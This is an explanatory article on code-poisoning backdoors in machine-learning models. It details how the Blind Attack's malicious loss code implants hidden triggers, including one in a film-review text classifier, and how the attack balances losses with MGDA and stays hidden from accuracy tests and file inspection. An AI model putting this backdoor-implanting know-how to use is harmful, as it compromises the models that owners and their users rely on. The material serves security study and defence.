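# Code-poisoning backdoors: hidden triggers implanted in machine-learning models by malicious code

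## Backdoors, triggers and the code that trains a model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training program sets by working through examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on inputs with a feature chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might label every sign correctly except a stop sign with a yellow sticker, which it labels as a speed limit sign.

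Most backdoor research concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training examples. In code poisoning, the attacker instead changes the programs that train, define, compile or run the model, and the training examples can be clean. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) presented this as a new route for backdoor attacks in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They were concerned that an organisation may take every training photograph with its own secure cameras and still get much of its training code from open-source projects, vendors and contractors.

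### One training step

Suppose a classifier has to sort small pictures of clothing into ten kinds. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for a widely used open-source training library, trains one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 such pictures with their correct labels. The program takes the pictures in batches of 64, and for each batch it goes through the same four operations:

1. It runs the model on the batch. For each picture the model outputs ten scores, which a standard formula converts into ten probabilities that add up to 1.
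2. It compares those probabilities with the correct labels and computes the loss value, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are.
3. It computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss value would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly.
4. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss value.

For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a model $\theta$ with loss criterion $L$ has loss $\ell = L(\theta(x), y)$ and gradient $g = \nabla \ell$. The simplest update replaces the weights $w$ with $w - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (0.001 in the tutorial). One pass over the 60,000 pictures takes 938 such updates.

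The usual criterion for classification is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ if that probability was 0.9, and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.303$ if it was 0.1. An untrained model with ten labels spreads its probability about evenly, so its loss should start near 2.303, and the loss on the tutorial's first batch is 2.298. After ten passes, the average loss on separate test pictures is 0.784, and the model labels 70.3% of them correctly.

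Training minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes because, as course notes from Duke University explain, a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which label scores highest. The gradient of the error count is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Cross-entropy always gives both a direction and a size for the adjustment. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct label's raw score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability on that label. This is −0.1 in the first case above and −0.9 in the second, so the derivative is nine times as large in magnitude for the badly wrong example.

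The optimizer, the component that changes the model's weights, works from the gradient of the loss. It has no separate description of the model's purpose, so if the loss is lower when the model learns a second behaviour as well as the intended one, training will produce both.

### A second task in the same model

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoor in just these terms. The model's owner wants it to do one job, the main task, and the attacker wants it to do another, the backdoor task, whenever the trigger is present. Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of inputs, $\mathcal{X}^*$ for the inputs that contain the trigger, $y$ for a correct label and $y^*$ for the label the attacker wants. A backdoored model $\theta^*$ then meets two conditions:

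$$\theta^*(x) = y \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \mathcal{X}^*$$

$$\theta^*(x^*) = y^* \quad \text{for every } x^* \in \mathcal{X}^*$$

The main task and the backdoor task share one set of outputs, whereas in ordinary multi-task learning each task has its own output layer. A backdoored sign classifier has only the labels its owner gave it, so the attacker has to pick $y^*$ from among them, and the malicious output looks like any other. Sharing outputs also makes the tasks conflict, because a stop sign with a sticker has one correct label under the main task and another under the backdoor task.

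*Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower definition, in which the model returns one fixed result for every triggered input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let $y^*$ depend on the input, so the backdoor can be a separate task. The equations describe an ideal under either definition. Trained models make mistakes on both the main task and the backdoor task, and researchers measure how often.

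In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) suggested picturing a backdoored model as two networks side by side. One classifies the input, the other only checks for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first when the second detects the trigger. An attacker who cannot add a network has to find weights that make the original one do all of this, and training finds them. In the backdoored digit classifiers that Gu and colleagues trained, some first-layer filters appeared to serve only to detect the trigger.

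### Kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in who must do what to activate them. A pixel-pattern trigger requires the attacker to edit the image file. In one *BadNets* experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image of a handwritten digit, where the dataset's ordinary images are always dark.

A physical trigger is an object placed in front of the camera. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The attacker does not have to edit the digital image, but Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that the object has to work across changes of angle, distance and light. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, mentions sunglasses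 and earrings as physical triggers against face recognition.

With a semantic trigger, the attacker does not need to alter the input, because the trigger is a feature that already appears in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's example is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative but labels any review positive if it contains the name "Ed Wood", a director famous for bad films. Whoever writes such a review sets off the backdoor without knowing it. The feature has to be rare because the model cannot give the same review both the correct label and the attacker's, so a common trigger would noticeably reduce accuracy on the main task.

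### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that it labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. For $M$ test inputs $x_i$, a function $T$ that adds the trigger and a single target label $y^*$, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\theta^*(T(x_i)) = y^*\right]$$

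where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if not. A careful test leaves out inputs that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would otherwise score close to 10%. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) applies this restriction and also reports the rate for a model that had no poisoning, as a baseline. (The "code models" of its title are models that process program code. Attacking one by altering its training examples is still data poisoning.)

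The usual check on a new model is to run it on held-out examples and see how many it gets right. Those examples are ordinary inputs, so they bear only on the first of the two conditions above, and a backdoored model meets that condition by design. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, set the two kinds of damage next to each other. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, once with clean data, once with random wrong labels on a share of the images, and once with a white 3 × 3 square and the label "0" on the same share. Their results with a fifth of the images altered:

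| Classifier | Clean data: accuracy | Wrong labels: accuracy | Backdoor: accuracy | Backdoor: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

The backdoor lowered logistic regression's accuracy by a quarter of a point, compared with seven points for wrong labels. With only 5% of the images altered, the random forest's accuracy rose from 94.75% to 94.80%, a difference of one image in the 2,000-image test set, and the model still classified every triggered image as a zero. The backdoor was less well hidden on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where it lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by 3.3 points when a fifth of the images carried it. But that loss could arouse suspicion only if someone knew what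 accuracy to expect from training without tampering.

### *BadNets* and data poisoning

NIST dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (2017). Gao and colleagues trace backdoors in neural networks back to 2013, but they also place the start of the wave of work on them in 2017. In *BadNets*, the attacker copies randomly chosen training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label the attacker wants, and puts them into the training set. Training then proceeds as usual, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that label in the same way as it learns everything else.

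Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on MNIST with all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and in some cases it was lower. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Another version of the attack made the network label each digit as the next one up, and it worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

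Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs and three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The backdoored detectors misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stickered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, which Gu and colleagues call comparable to the 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. With the bomb sticker, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a user who checked each kind of sign separately might have noticed. The backdoor also partly survived retraining. After they retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

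The attacker in *BadNets* is a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training job, or someone who publishes a ready-made model, and can change any training setting as well as the data. Gu and colleagues adjusted the step size and batch size in some runs to get training to converge, but their main tool was poisoned examples. Much of the later work has tried to use fewer and less conspicuous ones. Li and colleagues describe an early face-recognition attack that needed five poisoned samples in a training set of 600,000 images. *Checkerboard* (2026) reaches attack success of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by altering 20 images, or 0.04% of the training data. It leaves their labels correct, so comparing the images with their labels reveals no mismatch.

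A backdoor is a property of the finished model, and poisoning the training data is one way to produce it. That method has become so standard that *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) uses "backdoor attacks" and "data poisoning attacks" interchangeably. NIST lists control of the source code as a separate capability from control of the training data, and notes that an attacker can use it to mount backdoor attacks.

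### The software behind a training run

The four operations of a training step take a few lines of code, but those lines depend on a lot of other software. PyTorch provides or supports a separate component for most of the jobs below, and other people's code in each component affects the result.

- Data-loading code reads the stored examples and hands them to the training program in batches.
- Augmentation code varies the examples on the way, for instance by cropping or flipping pictures. Developers often plug in open-source versions without inspecting them, according to *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022).
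- The model definition lays down the layers of the network and the order in which data pass through them.
- Loss code computes the loss value from the outputs and the labels.
- The optimizer changes the weights.
- A compiler translates the trained model into instructions for particular hardware. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, inserted backdoors at this stage, after the preparation of the data and the training were over.

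All of these rely on general-purpose libraries, and NIST gives the random number generator as an example of something an attacker might alter. The divisions are not strict. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that in the popular library transformers, each model's definition includes the loss computation.

Code poisoning is a malicious change to any of this software that alters what the model does. The change may steer the weights during training, or it may leave them alone and alter the model's structure or compiled form. A tampered library that steals passwords from the training machine but does not affect the model is ordinary malware, not code poisoning.

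Gao and colleagues rank code poisoning as the attack that requires the least from the attacker, who needs no access to training data, and that could reach the most victims, since many projects build on the same few frameworks. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's version, the Blind Attack, the attacker adds malicious code to the loss computation without seeing the data, the training run or the finished model.

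## How the Blind Attack works

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov first posted the Blind Attack in May 2020 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021. The attack changes only the loss computation. The stored data, the model's architecture, the loss criterion, the learning rate and the optimizer all stay as the owner set them. The altered code returns a loss that is low only when the model does both the main task and the backdoor task well.

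### What the attacker knows

The attacker writes the malicious code before anyone trains with it and has no contact with it afterwards. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the architectures the owner is likely to choose, but not the training examples or the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size). The attacker also doesn't learn how the training run went or get a copy of the model.

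The code is in a different position from its author, because it runs inside the owner's training program:

| | The attacker | The attack code, while training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Knows only their general kind | Receives each batch with its labels |
| Model | Knows only likely architectures | Can run it and compute gradients |
| Optimizer | No access | No access |
| Finished model | No access | No longer running |

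"Blind" therefore refers to the attacker. The code processes every batch, but the attacker has to write it without knowing what the batches will contain and gets no feedback on whether it worked.

The malicious code can't access the optimizer, so it can compute gradients but can't apply them to the weights. It can influence the weights only through the single number it returns as the loss. This restriction is a modelling assumption more than a technical barrier, because code that has access to a PyTorch model can normally write to its weights. Following the restriction limits what the attacker can do, but it keeps the malicious change within the one function that computes the loss.

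### Why loss code was a plausible target

In 2021, three of the most popular open-source projects built on PyTorch were transformers, fairseq (a toolkit for translation and other text tasks) and fast.ai (a general training library). Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that all three contained several loss computations for complex image or language tasks. In fairseq and fast.ai, separate modules computed the loss from the model, the inputs and the labels, so the attack code would have everything it needs in one place.

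The automated tests in these projects checked the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number instead of a list of 64, but not its value. A loss of 0.105, a loss of 2.303 and a loss with a backdoor term added would all pass. Testing the value is harder because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness in the system. Human review was therefore the main safeguard, but the projects had thousands of copies, many of them private, whose review procedures outsiders could not see. Gao and colleagues likewise describe auditing and testing this code as hard in practice.

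Three projects are a small sample, but a larger survey had similar results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects written with TensorFlow, PyTorch's main rival. Of these, 68% had no unit tests, which are small programs that each check one component. In the rest, loss functions were among the least tested components. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers usually call a loss function from an established library and so see no need to test it again. This is reasonable for each developer, but it means that many projects rely on the library's own tests.

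An accidental bug in the transformers library showed that a wrong loss value can persist unnoticed. Programs that lack the memory for a large batch often split it into smaller ones and add up the results before changing the weights. Suppose one small batch has 10 words with an average loss of 1 and another has 90 words with an average loss of 3. The correct average over all 100 words is 2.8, but the library averaged the two batch averages, which gives 2. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), a post by the team that maintains the library, the problem had been there "for some time". It was found when someone compared losses with the splitting turned on and off and saw that they didn't match, as they should have.

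A falling loss doesn't prove that the code is right either. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. It found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent, meaning that training continued with no error message. In one case, a framework loaded some of a model's weight matrices with their rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of the correct 1.48, but it still fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training. The system now recomputes the loss independently, which none of the 2021 tests did.

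All of these were accidents, so they don't show how often anyone tampers with loss code on purpose. They do support the Blind Attack's narrower assumption that a wrong loss value can go unnoticed during ordinary development.

What malicious loss code can do also depends on what the library passes to it. The Blind Attack needs the model and its inputs because it runs the model again on altered inputs. *Trainer features*, in Hugging Face's current transformers documentation, describes two ways to customise the loss. A developer can supply a function that receives the model's outputs and the labels after the model has run, or override a method that also controls how the model runs. The attack is much better suited to the method, because the function receives neither the model nor the inputs as arguments.

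### From one batch to two losses

On a training step that the attack affects, the code goes through these operations:

1. It runs the model on the batch and computes the normal loss, $\ell_m = L(\theta(x), y)$.
2. It makes triggered inputs $x^* = \mu(x)$ and the labels the attacker wants for them, $y^* = \nu(x, y)$. The functions $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the synthesizers.
3. It runs the same model on the triggered inputs and computes the backdoor loss with the owner's own criterion, $\ell_{m^*} = L(\theta(x^*), y^*)$.
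4. It combines the losses into one number and returns that number in place of $\ell_m$:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*} \; [\, + \, \alpha_2 \ell_{ev} \,]$$

The weights $\alpha$ set how much each loss counts. The optional term in brackets lets an attacker train the model to evade a particular defence. Training then continues as normal with the number the code returned.

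In the clothing classifier example, the attacker might want every picture with a certain bright pixel labelled "bag". The classifier already gives correct labels a probability of 0.9 on ordinary pictures, so $\ell_m$ is 0.105. It still classifies a shirt with the bright pixel as a shirt, and if it gives "bag" a probability of only 0.01 there, $\ell_{m^*}$ is 4.605. With weights of 0.4 on the main loss and 0.6 on the backdoor loss, the combined loss is about 2.81. Reducing the main loss to zero would lower this total by only about 0.04, so most of the remaining improvement comes from learning the backdoor. Once the classifier also gives "bag" a probability of 0.9 on triggered pictures, the combined loss is 0.105.

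The triggered pictures exist only in memory, and only during the training step that uses them. The files on disk don't change, so someone who inspected them before or after training would find 60,000 clean pictures with correct labels.

An attacker who can't see the data has to write synthesizers that work on any data the program receives. Synthesizers for the input are often easy to write. A pixel synthesizer overwrites the same few positions in every image, and a synthesizer for the "Ed Wood" backdoor writes the name into each review. To write either one, the attacker needs to know only general facts about the data, such as the layout of an image or the way the program encodes text.

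The label synthesizer $\nu$ can need more information. In the simplest case it returns a constant, but the attacker must still know which number stands for "bag" in the owner's list of classes. This numbering is public for a standard dataset but may not be for a private one. For a backdoor that turns each digit into the next one up, like the one in *BadNets*, $\nu$ can compute the backdoor label from the correct label, which is already in memory. Backdoors are difficult when their labels don't follow from anything the code normally receives, as in face identification, discussed below.

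### Why weights fixed in advance can fail

The simplest way to combine the losses is to write fixed weights into the code, say one half each. An attacker who controlled the training could try several pairs, measure accuracy on both tasks and keep the best pair, but a blind attacker gets no measurements and can't change the weights after releasing the code. The model may not learn the backdoor if its weight is too small, and too large a weight hurts the main task, so the owner may notice or throw the model away.

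The right weights depend on the data and the model, and they can change during training. To see why, it helps to look at how one step affects each task. Write $g_1$ for the gradient of the main loss and $g_2$ for the gradient of the backdoor loss, and let the optimizer move the weights by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is the combined gradient. For a small step, the loss of task $i$ falls by approximately

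$$\eta \, (d \cdot g_i)$$

The dot product $d \cdot g_i$ multiplies matching components and adds the results. If it is positive, the step helps task $i$. If it is zero, the step makes no progress on that task under this first-order approximation. If it is negative, the step makes the task worse.

Consider a toy model with only two adjustable weights, where the main gradient is $(2, 0)$ and the backdoor gradient is $(-1, 1)$. The tasks conflict over the first weight, since lowering it helps the main task and hurts the backdoor. Only the backdoor depends on the second. Four ways of combining the two gradients give:

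| Weight on main task | Weight on backdoor | Combined gradient $d$ | Progress on main task | Progress on backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (2, 0) | 4 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | (−0.1, 0.7) | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training, in the top row, makes the model worse at the backdoor task. With equal weights, only the main task benefits from the step. In this example, a step helps both tasks only if the weight on the main task is between one third and one half.

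Suppose some steps later the main task's gradient has shrunk to $(1, 0)$ and the backdoor's is still $(-1, 1)$. For the step to help both tasks, the weight on the main task must now lie between one half and two thirds. That range doesn't overlap with the earlier one, so no fixed pair of weights helps both tasks on both steps.

Training doesn't have to help every task on every step, though, and researchers disagree about how much worse fixed weights perform in practice. In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, Sener and Koltun (2018) argue that a weighted sum makes sense only when the tasks don't compete, which they say is rare. They trained one network to read two overlapping handwritten digits. With equal weights, it read the left digit correctly 96.46% of the time and the right digit 94.99%, compared with 97.23% and 95.90% for two separate networks. No fixed weights they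 tried matched the separate networks, but their version of MGDA reached 97.26% and 95.90%.

Later work is more favorable to fixed weights. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that they can't reach some trade-offs between tasks, but cites several large experiments in which they matched or outperformed more complex methods. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) also found them competitive, though in some settings the results varied widely. Both papers treat choosing the weights as the difficult part. An ordinary researcher has to search at length for good weights, and a blind attacker can't search at all, so the attacker still has reason to compute the weights during training even if good fixed weights usually exist.

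### How MGDA computes the weights

The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) comes from Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, a general mathematical paper from the French research institute INRIA. It looks for a direction that improves all objectives at once. For $k$ tasks with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$, it chooses the weights that solve

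$$\min_{\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k} \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1, \;\; \alpha_i \ge 0$$

In words, it finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. The weights must add up to 1, because otherwise setting them all to zero would give the shortest vector and the model wouldn't train. They can't be negative, because a negative weight would make the combined loss reward the model for doing badly at that task.

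The shortest vector is useful because a step along it can help both tasks. With two gradients, the possible weighted averages form the line segment between their tips, and the shortest vector runs from the origin to the nearest point on that segment. If that point lies between the two ends, the vector meets the segment at a right angle, so its dot product with both gradients is the same and the step helps both tasks equally.

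For two tasks, Sener and Koltun give the solution as a formula. The weight on the main task is

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1) \cdot g_2}{\| g_1 - g_2 \|^2}$$

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range, and the backdoor gets $1 - \alpha$. In the toy model, $g_2 - g_1$ is $(-3, 1)$. Its dot product with $(-1, 1)$ is 4 and its squared length is 10, so the main task gets 0.4 and the backdoor 0.6. The combined gradient is

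$$0.4 \times (2, 0) + 0.6 \times (-1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6)$$

and its dot product with each task's gradient is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, both losses fall by approximately 0.04.

The value 0.4 is also the squared length of $(0.2, 0.6)$. In general, every task's dot product with the MGDA direction is at least the squared length of that direction, a rule used in a proof in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026). So unless the direction is zero, a small enough step helps every task. According to *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization*, an INRIA paper, the tasks often make equal progress by construction. Progress is unequal when the nearest point is an end of the segment. One task then gets the full weight, and the step still helps the other.

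*MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) describes this another way: among all directions of a given length, MGDA picks the one that gives the least-improved task the largest improvement. This suits a blind attacker well, because someone who can't check either accuracy has good reason to want a method that favors whichever task is doing worse at each step.

No such simple formula applies when there are more than two tasks, as with the optional third loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov follow Sener and Koltun in using the Frank-Wolfe method. The solver starts with equal weights and finds the task that the current combination helps least. It moves some weight to that task, choosing the amount that makes the combined vector shortest, and repeats until the weights stop changing. In the toy model, both weights start at 0.5, and the backdoor makes no progress. The solver moves 0.1 of the weight to the backdoor, giving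 it 0.6 and leaving the other task 0.4. Both tasks then progress equally, and the solver stops.

The task weights satisfy the constraints at every step, because the solver only mixes one valid set with another. The solver also takes little compute compared with calculating the gradients. Even if the model has millions of parameters, the solver needs only the dot products between the tasks' gradients, which for two tasks form a table of four numbers.

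The attack code passes the number $0.4\,\ell_m + 0.6\,\ell_{m^*}$ because it has no way to pass the vector $(0.2, 0.6)$ to the optimizer. The code treats 0.4 and 0.6 as constants, so the gradient of this combined loss is exactly the weighted sum of the two gradients. When the owner's program computes the gradient as usual, it recovers the vector that MGDA chose. *MAdam* (2026), a paper on combining MGDA-like methods with a popular optimizer, describes the same convention of treating the weights as constants.

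### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers a single small step with exact gradients. Désidéri proved that repeated steps lead to a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero and no direction improves all the tasks at once to first order. The model at such a point may still perform poorly on both tasks. For example, if the main gradient were $(2, 0)$ and the backdoor gradient $(-1, 0)$, weights of one third and two thirds would cancel them, and training would stop even if both losses were still high.

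The two tasks rarely conflict so directly in a backdoor attack. The code computes $\ell_m$ on ordinary inputs, which seldom contain the trigger, and $\ell_{m^*}$ on inputs that do. A network with enough spare capacity can learn to treat the two groups differently, as the *BadNets* classifiers did.

Real training also uses small random batches, so each gradient is only an estimate. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) cites work from 2022 showing that MGDA can fail to converge under these conditions. The attacker needs only a model that performs well on both tasks, and whether the attack produces one has to be determined by experiment rather than from the theorem.

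MGDA also tends to give too much weight to tasks with small gradients, as *MGDA-Decoupled* points out. Backdoors are usually simpler than main tasks, so a model may learn the backdoor early, after which the backdoor's gradient shrinks. If the backdoor gradient in the toy model falls to $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and the main gradient stays at $(2, 0)$, MGDA puts about 95% of the weight on the backdoor. Progress on each task drops from 0.4 to about 0.009 per unit of step size. Both tasks still improve, but the main task improves very slowly, which an attacker wants to avoid. Researchers have proposed ways to rescale the gradients before computing the weights, but a method that ignores gradient size completely treats a task the model has already learned like one it has not.

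### When the attack runs and what it costs

An ordinary training step has one forward pass, which runs the model on the batch, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The Blind Attack adds one forward pass on the triggered inputs and two backward passes, one for each loss, so that MGDA has two gradients to compare. The owner's program then does its usual backward pass on the combined loss. This repeats much of the earlier computation, because the attack code can't supply the program with the gradients it already computed.

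Memory use rises too. During a forward pass, PyTorch records a computational graph, the list of operations that led from the input to the loss, and keeps it until the backward pass has used it. Two forward passes leave two graphs in memory at once.

Sener and Koltun had the same computational problem because plain MGDA needs a backward pass for every task. They solved this by comparing gradients at an intermediate layer, where one backward pass is enough for all the tasks. But they designed this method for networks in which each task has its own output layers on top of a shared part, and a backdoored model has a single set of outputs for both tasks.

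Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduce the overhead mainly by attacking during only part of the training run. This is enough because a backdoor such as labelling every image with a particular pixel as a bag is much easier to learn than the main task. The code can wait until training nears convergence, when the loss has almost stopped falling. It can detect this by comparing the loss with a threshold or tracking how fast the loss is changing. They used a threshold of 2 when training a model from scratch on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The loss for an untrained model with that many classes starts at about 6.9.

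A fixed threshold has some of the same problem as fixed weights, because the attacker has to guess how the owner's losses will behave. The guess is fairly safe for a public dataset with a standard training setup. For an unfamiliar task, tracking how fast the losses change requires less advance knowledge. When the owner fine-tunes a pre-trained model for a new task, there is no reason to wait, so the attack runs from the beginning.

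The code can save more computation by attacking only some batches or by reusing MGDA's weights for several steps. Reusing the weights avoids the two extra backward passes on those steps but still requires the extra forward pass. The reused weights are slightly out of date, which is a mild form of the fixed-weight problem.

Batch normalisation, a component of many image models, causes a different problem. A batch-normalisation layer rescales its values using the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both, which the model uses after training, when inputs may arrive one at a time. Suppose one of the layer's values averages 1 on ordinary batches and 5 on batches where every picture has the trigger. If the program alternates between the two, the running average of the mean settles around 3. The finished model would then use the wrong mean to rescale values from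 ordinary pictures, and its accuracy could suffer.

To prevent this, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the synthesizers change only a fraction of the batch when the model contains such layers. If a quarter of the pictures have the trigger, the altered batch has a mean of 2 and the running average stays near 1.5. The backdoor loss is then computed on a mixture of triggered and ordinary pictures, and MGDA balances it against the main loss as before. The attack otherwise affects the model only through the loss, but an extra forward pass changes the running averages directly.

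### Face identification as a test of "blind"

An attacker can easily write a constant-label backdoor blind. One of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's more ambitious backdoors puts more strain on the word.

The owner trains a model to count the faces in a photograph, with five possible answers from "1" to "5 or more". When the trigger, a single altered pixel, is present, the model identifies people instead. Four of the five outputs then each stand for a particular person, and the fifth means that none of them is in the photograph. Anyone who knows the trigger and what each output stands for can use a seemingly harmless counting model to check photographs for these four people.

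To compute the backdoor loss, the attack code must identify the people in each training photograph. The labels are not enough because they give only the number of people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the code could read the identities from the image's metadata or run its own classifier.

Metadata would have to contain names and reach the loss computation. By that point in a typical image pipeline, the data-loading code has converted each file into an array of pixel values and discarded the rest. The collection used in the experiment includes tags that identify the people in each photograph, but an owner who only wants to count faces does not need them.

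A classifier inside the attack code would avoid the need for metadata. The attacker would have to train it beforehand on other photographs of the four people and ship it with the loss code. The classifier would be a much larger addition than a function that changes one pixel, and it would add computation to every attacked step.

The attack still counts as blind either way, but the amount the attacker must know in advance changes. The four people must appear in the owner's photographs often enough for the model to learn their faces. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked four at random from the people with more than 100 images each in the collection, which requires looking at the data. An attacker outside the laboratory would need another reason to expect particular people in the photographs, such as knowing that the owner employs them and has cameras in its offices.

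## What the Blind Attack achieved in experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the Blind Attack on four tasks: recognising objects, reading two-digit numbers, counting faces and classifying film reviews. For each task, they compared an ordinary model with one trained using the malicious loss code. They were not yet trying to evade any defence, so the loss contained no evasion term.

| Main task | Training | Trigger | What the trigger causes | Clean accuracy: ordinary model | Clean accuracy: backdoored model | Attack success: ordinary model | Attack success: backdoored model |
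|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | From scratch | 9-pixel pattern | Label "hen" | 65.3% | 65.3% | 0% | 99% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | Fine-tuning | 9-pixel pattern | Label "hen" | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 99% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | Fine-tuning | Single pixel | Label "hen" | 69.1% | 68.9% | 0% | 99% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | Fine-tuning | Toy figure | Label "hen" | 69.1% | 68.7% | 0% | 99% |
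| Two-digit numbers | From scratch | Two pixel patterns | Adds or multiplies the digits | 95.8% | 96.0% | 10% (add), 1% (multiply) | 95% (both) |
| Face counting | Fine-tuning | Single pixel | Identifies four people | 87.3% | 86.9% | 4% | 62% |
| Film reviews | Fine-tuning | The name "Ed Wood" | Label "positive" | 91.4% | 91.3% | 53% | 98% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points. Attack success was high on every task except face identification, the hardest of the backdoor tasks.

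### Small and physical triggers on ImageNet

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs. According to them, nobody had demonstrated a backdoor attack on ImageNet before. They used ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and picked "hen" at random as the label for every triggered photograph.

Training the network from scratch used the settings from PyTorch's published examples, without adjusting them to suit the attack. Training lasted 90 passes over the data, with the learning rate cut to a tenth every 30 passes. The attack's loss threshold of 2 delayed its start until after the second cut. About a third of the training run was therefore enough to implant a backdoor that worked 99% of the time, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

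The fine-tuning runs started from a network that already scored 69.1% and lasted only five passes, with the attack active throughout. The 9-pixel pattern again did not reduce clean accuracy. The single pixel reduced it by 0.2 points, or two extra mistakes per 1,000 photographs. The one-pixel trigger in *BadNets* had a dark background, but in ordinary photographs any pixel can have almost any colour, so one bright pixel stands out much less. In Arctic photographs, for example, white pixels are ineffective as triggers.

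The physical trigger was a toy Android figure. The attack code had no photographs of the toy, so it drew green and yellow rectangles on the training images as a crude substitute. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then photographed the real toy at a zoo to test the backdoor. The experiment shows that a drawn substitute can work, which matters for a blind attack because an attacker who can't see the owner's photographs can't place a real object in them. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give no separate success rate for the zoo photographs and didn't systematically vary the distance, angle or light, so the experiment doesn't establish how reliably the substitute works.

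### Two backdoors in one model

The second experiment put two backdoors into one model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov placed pairs of MNIST digits side by side to create 60,000 images of two-digit numbers, and trained a small network to choose among 100 labels. One pixel pattern in the lower left corner made the model add the two digits, and another pattern in the same corner made it multiply them. An image of 73 was labeled 73 without a trigger, 10 with the addition trigger and 21 with the multiplication trigger. The researchers give automated check cashing as an example of where this would matter, because a trigger would change the amount of money.

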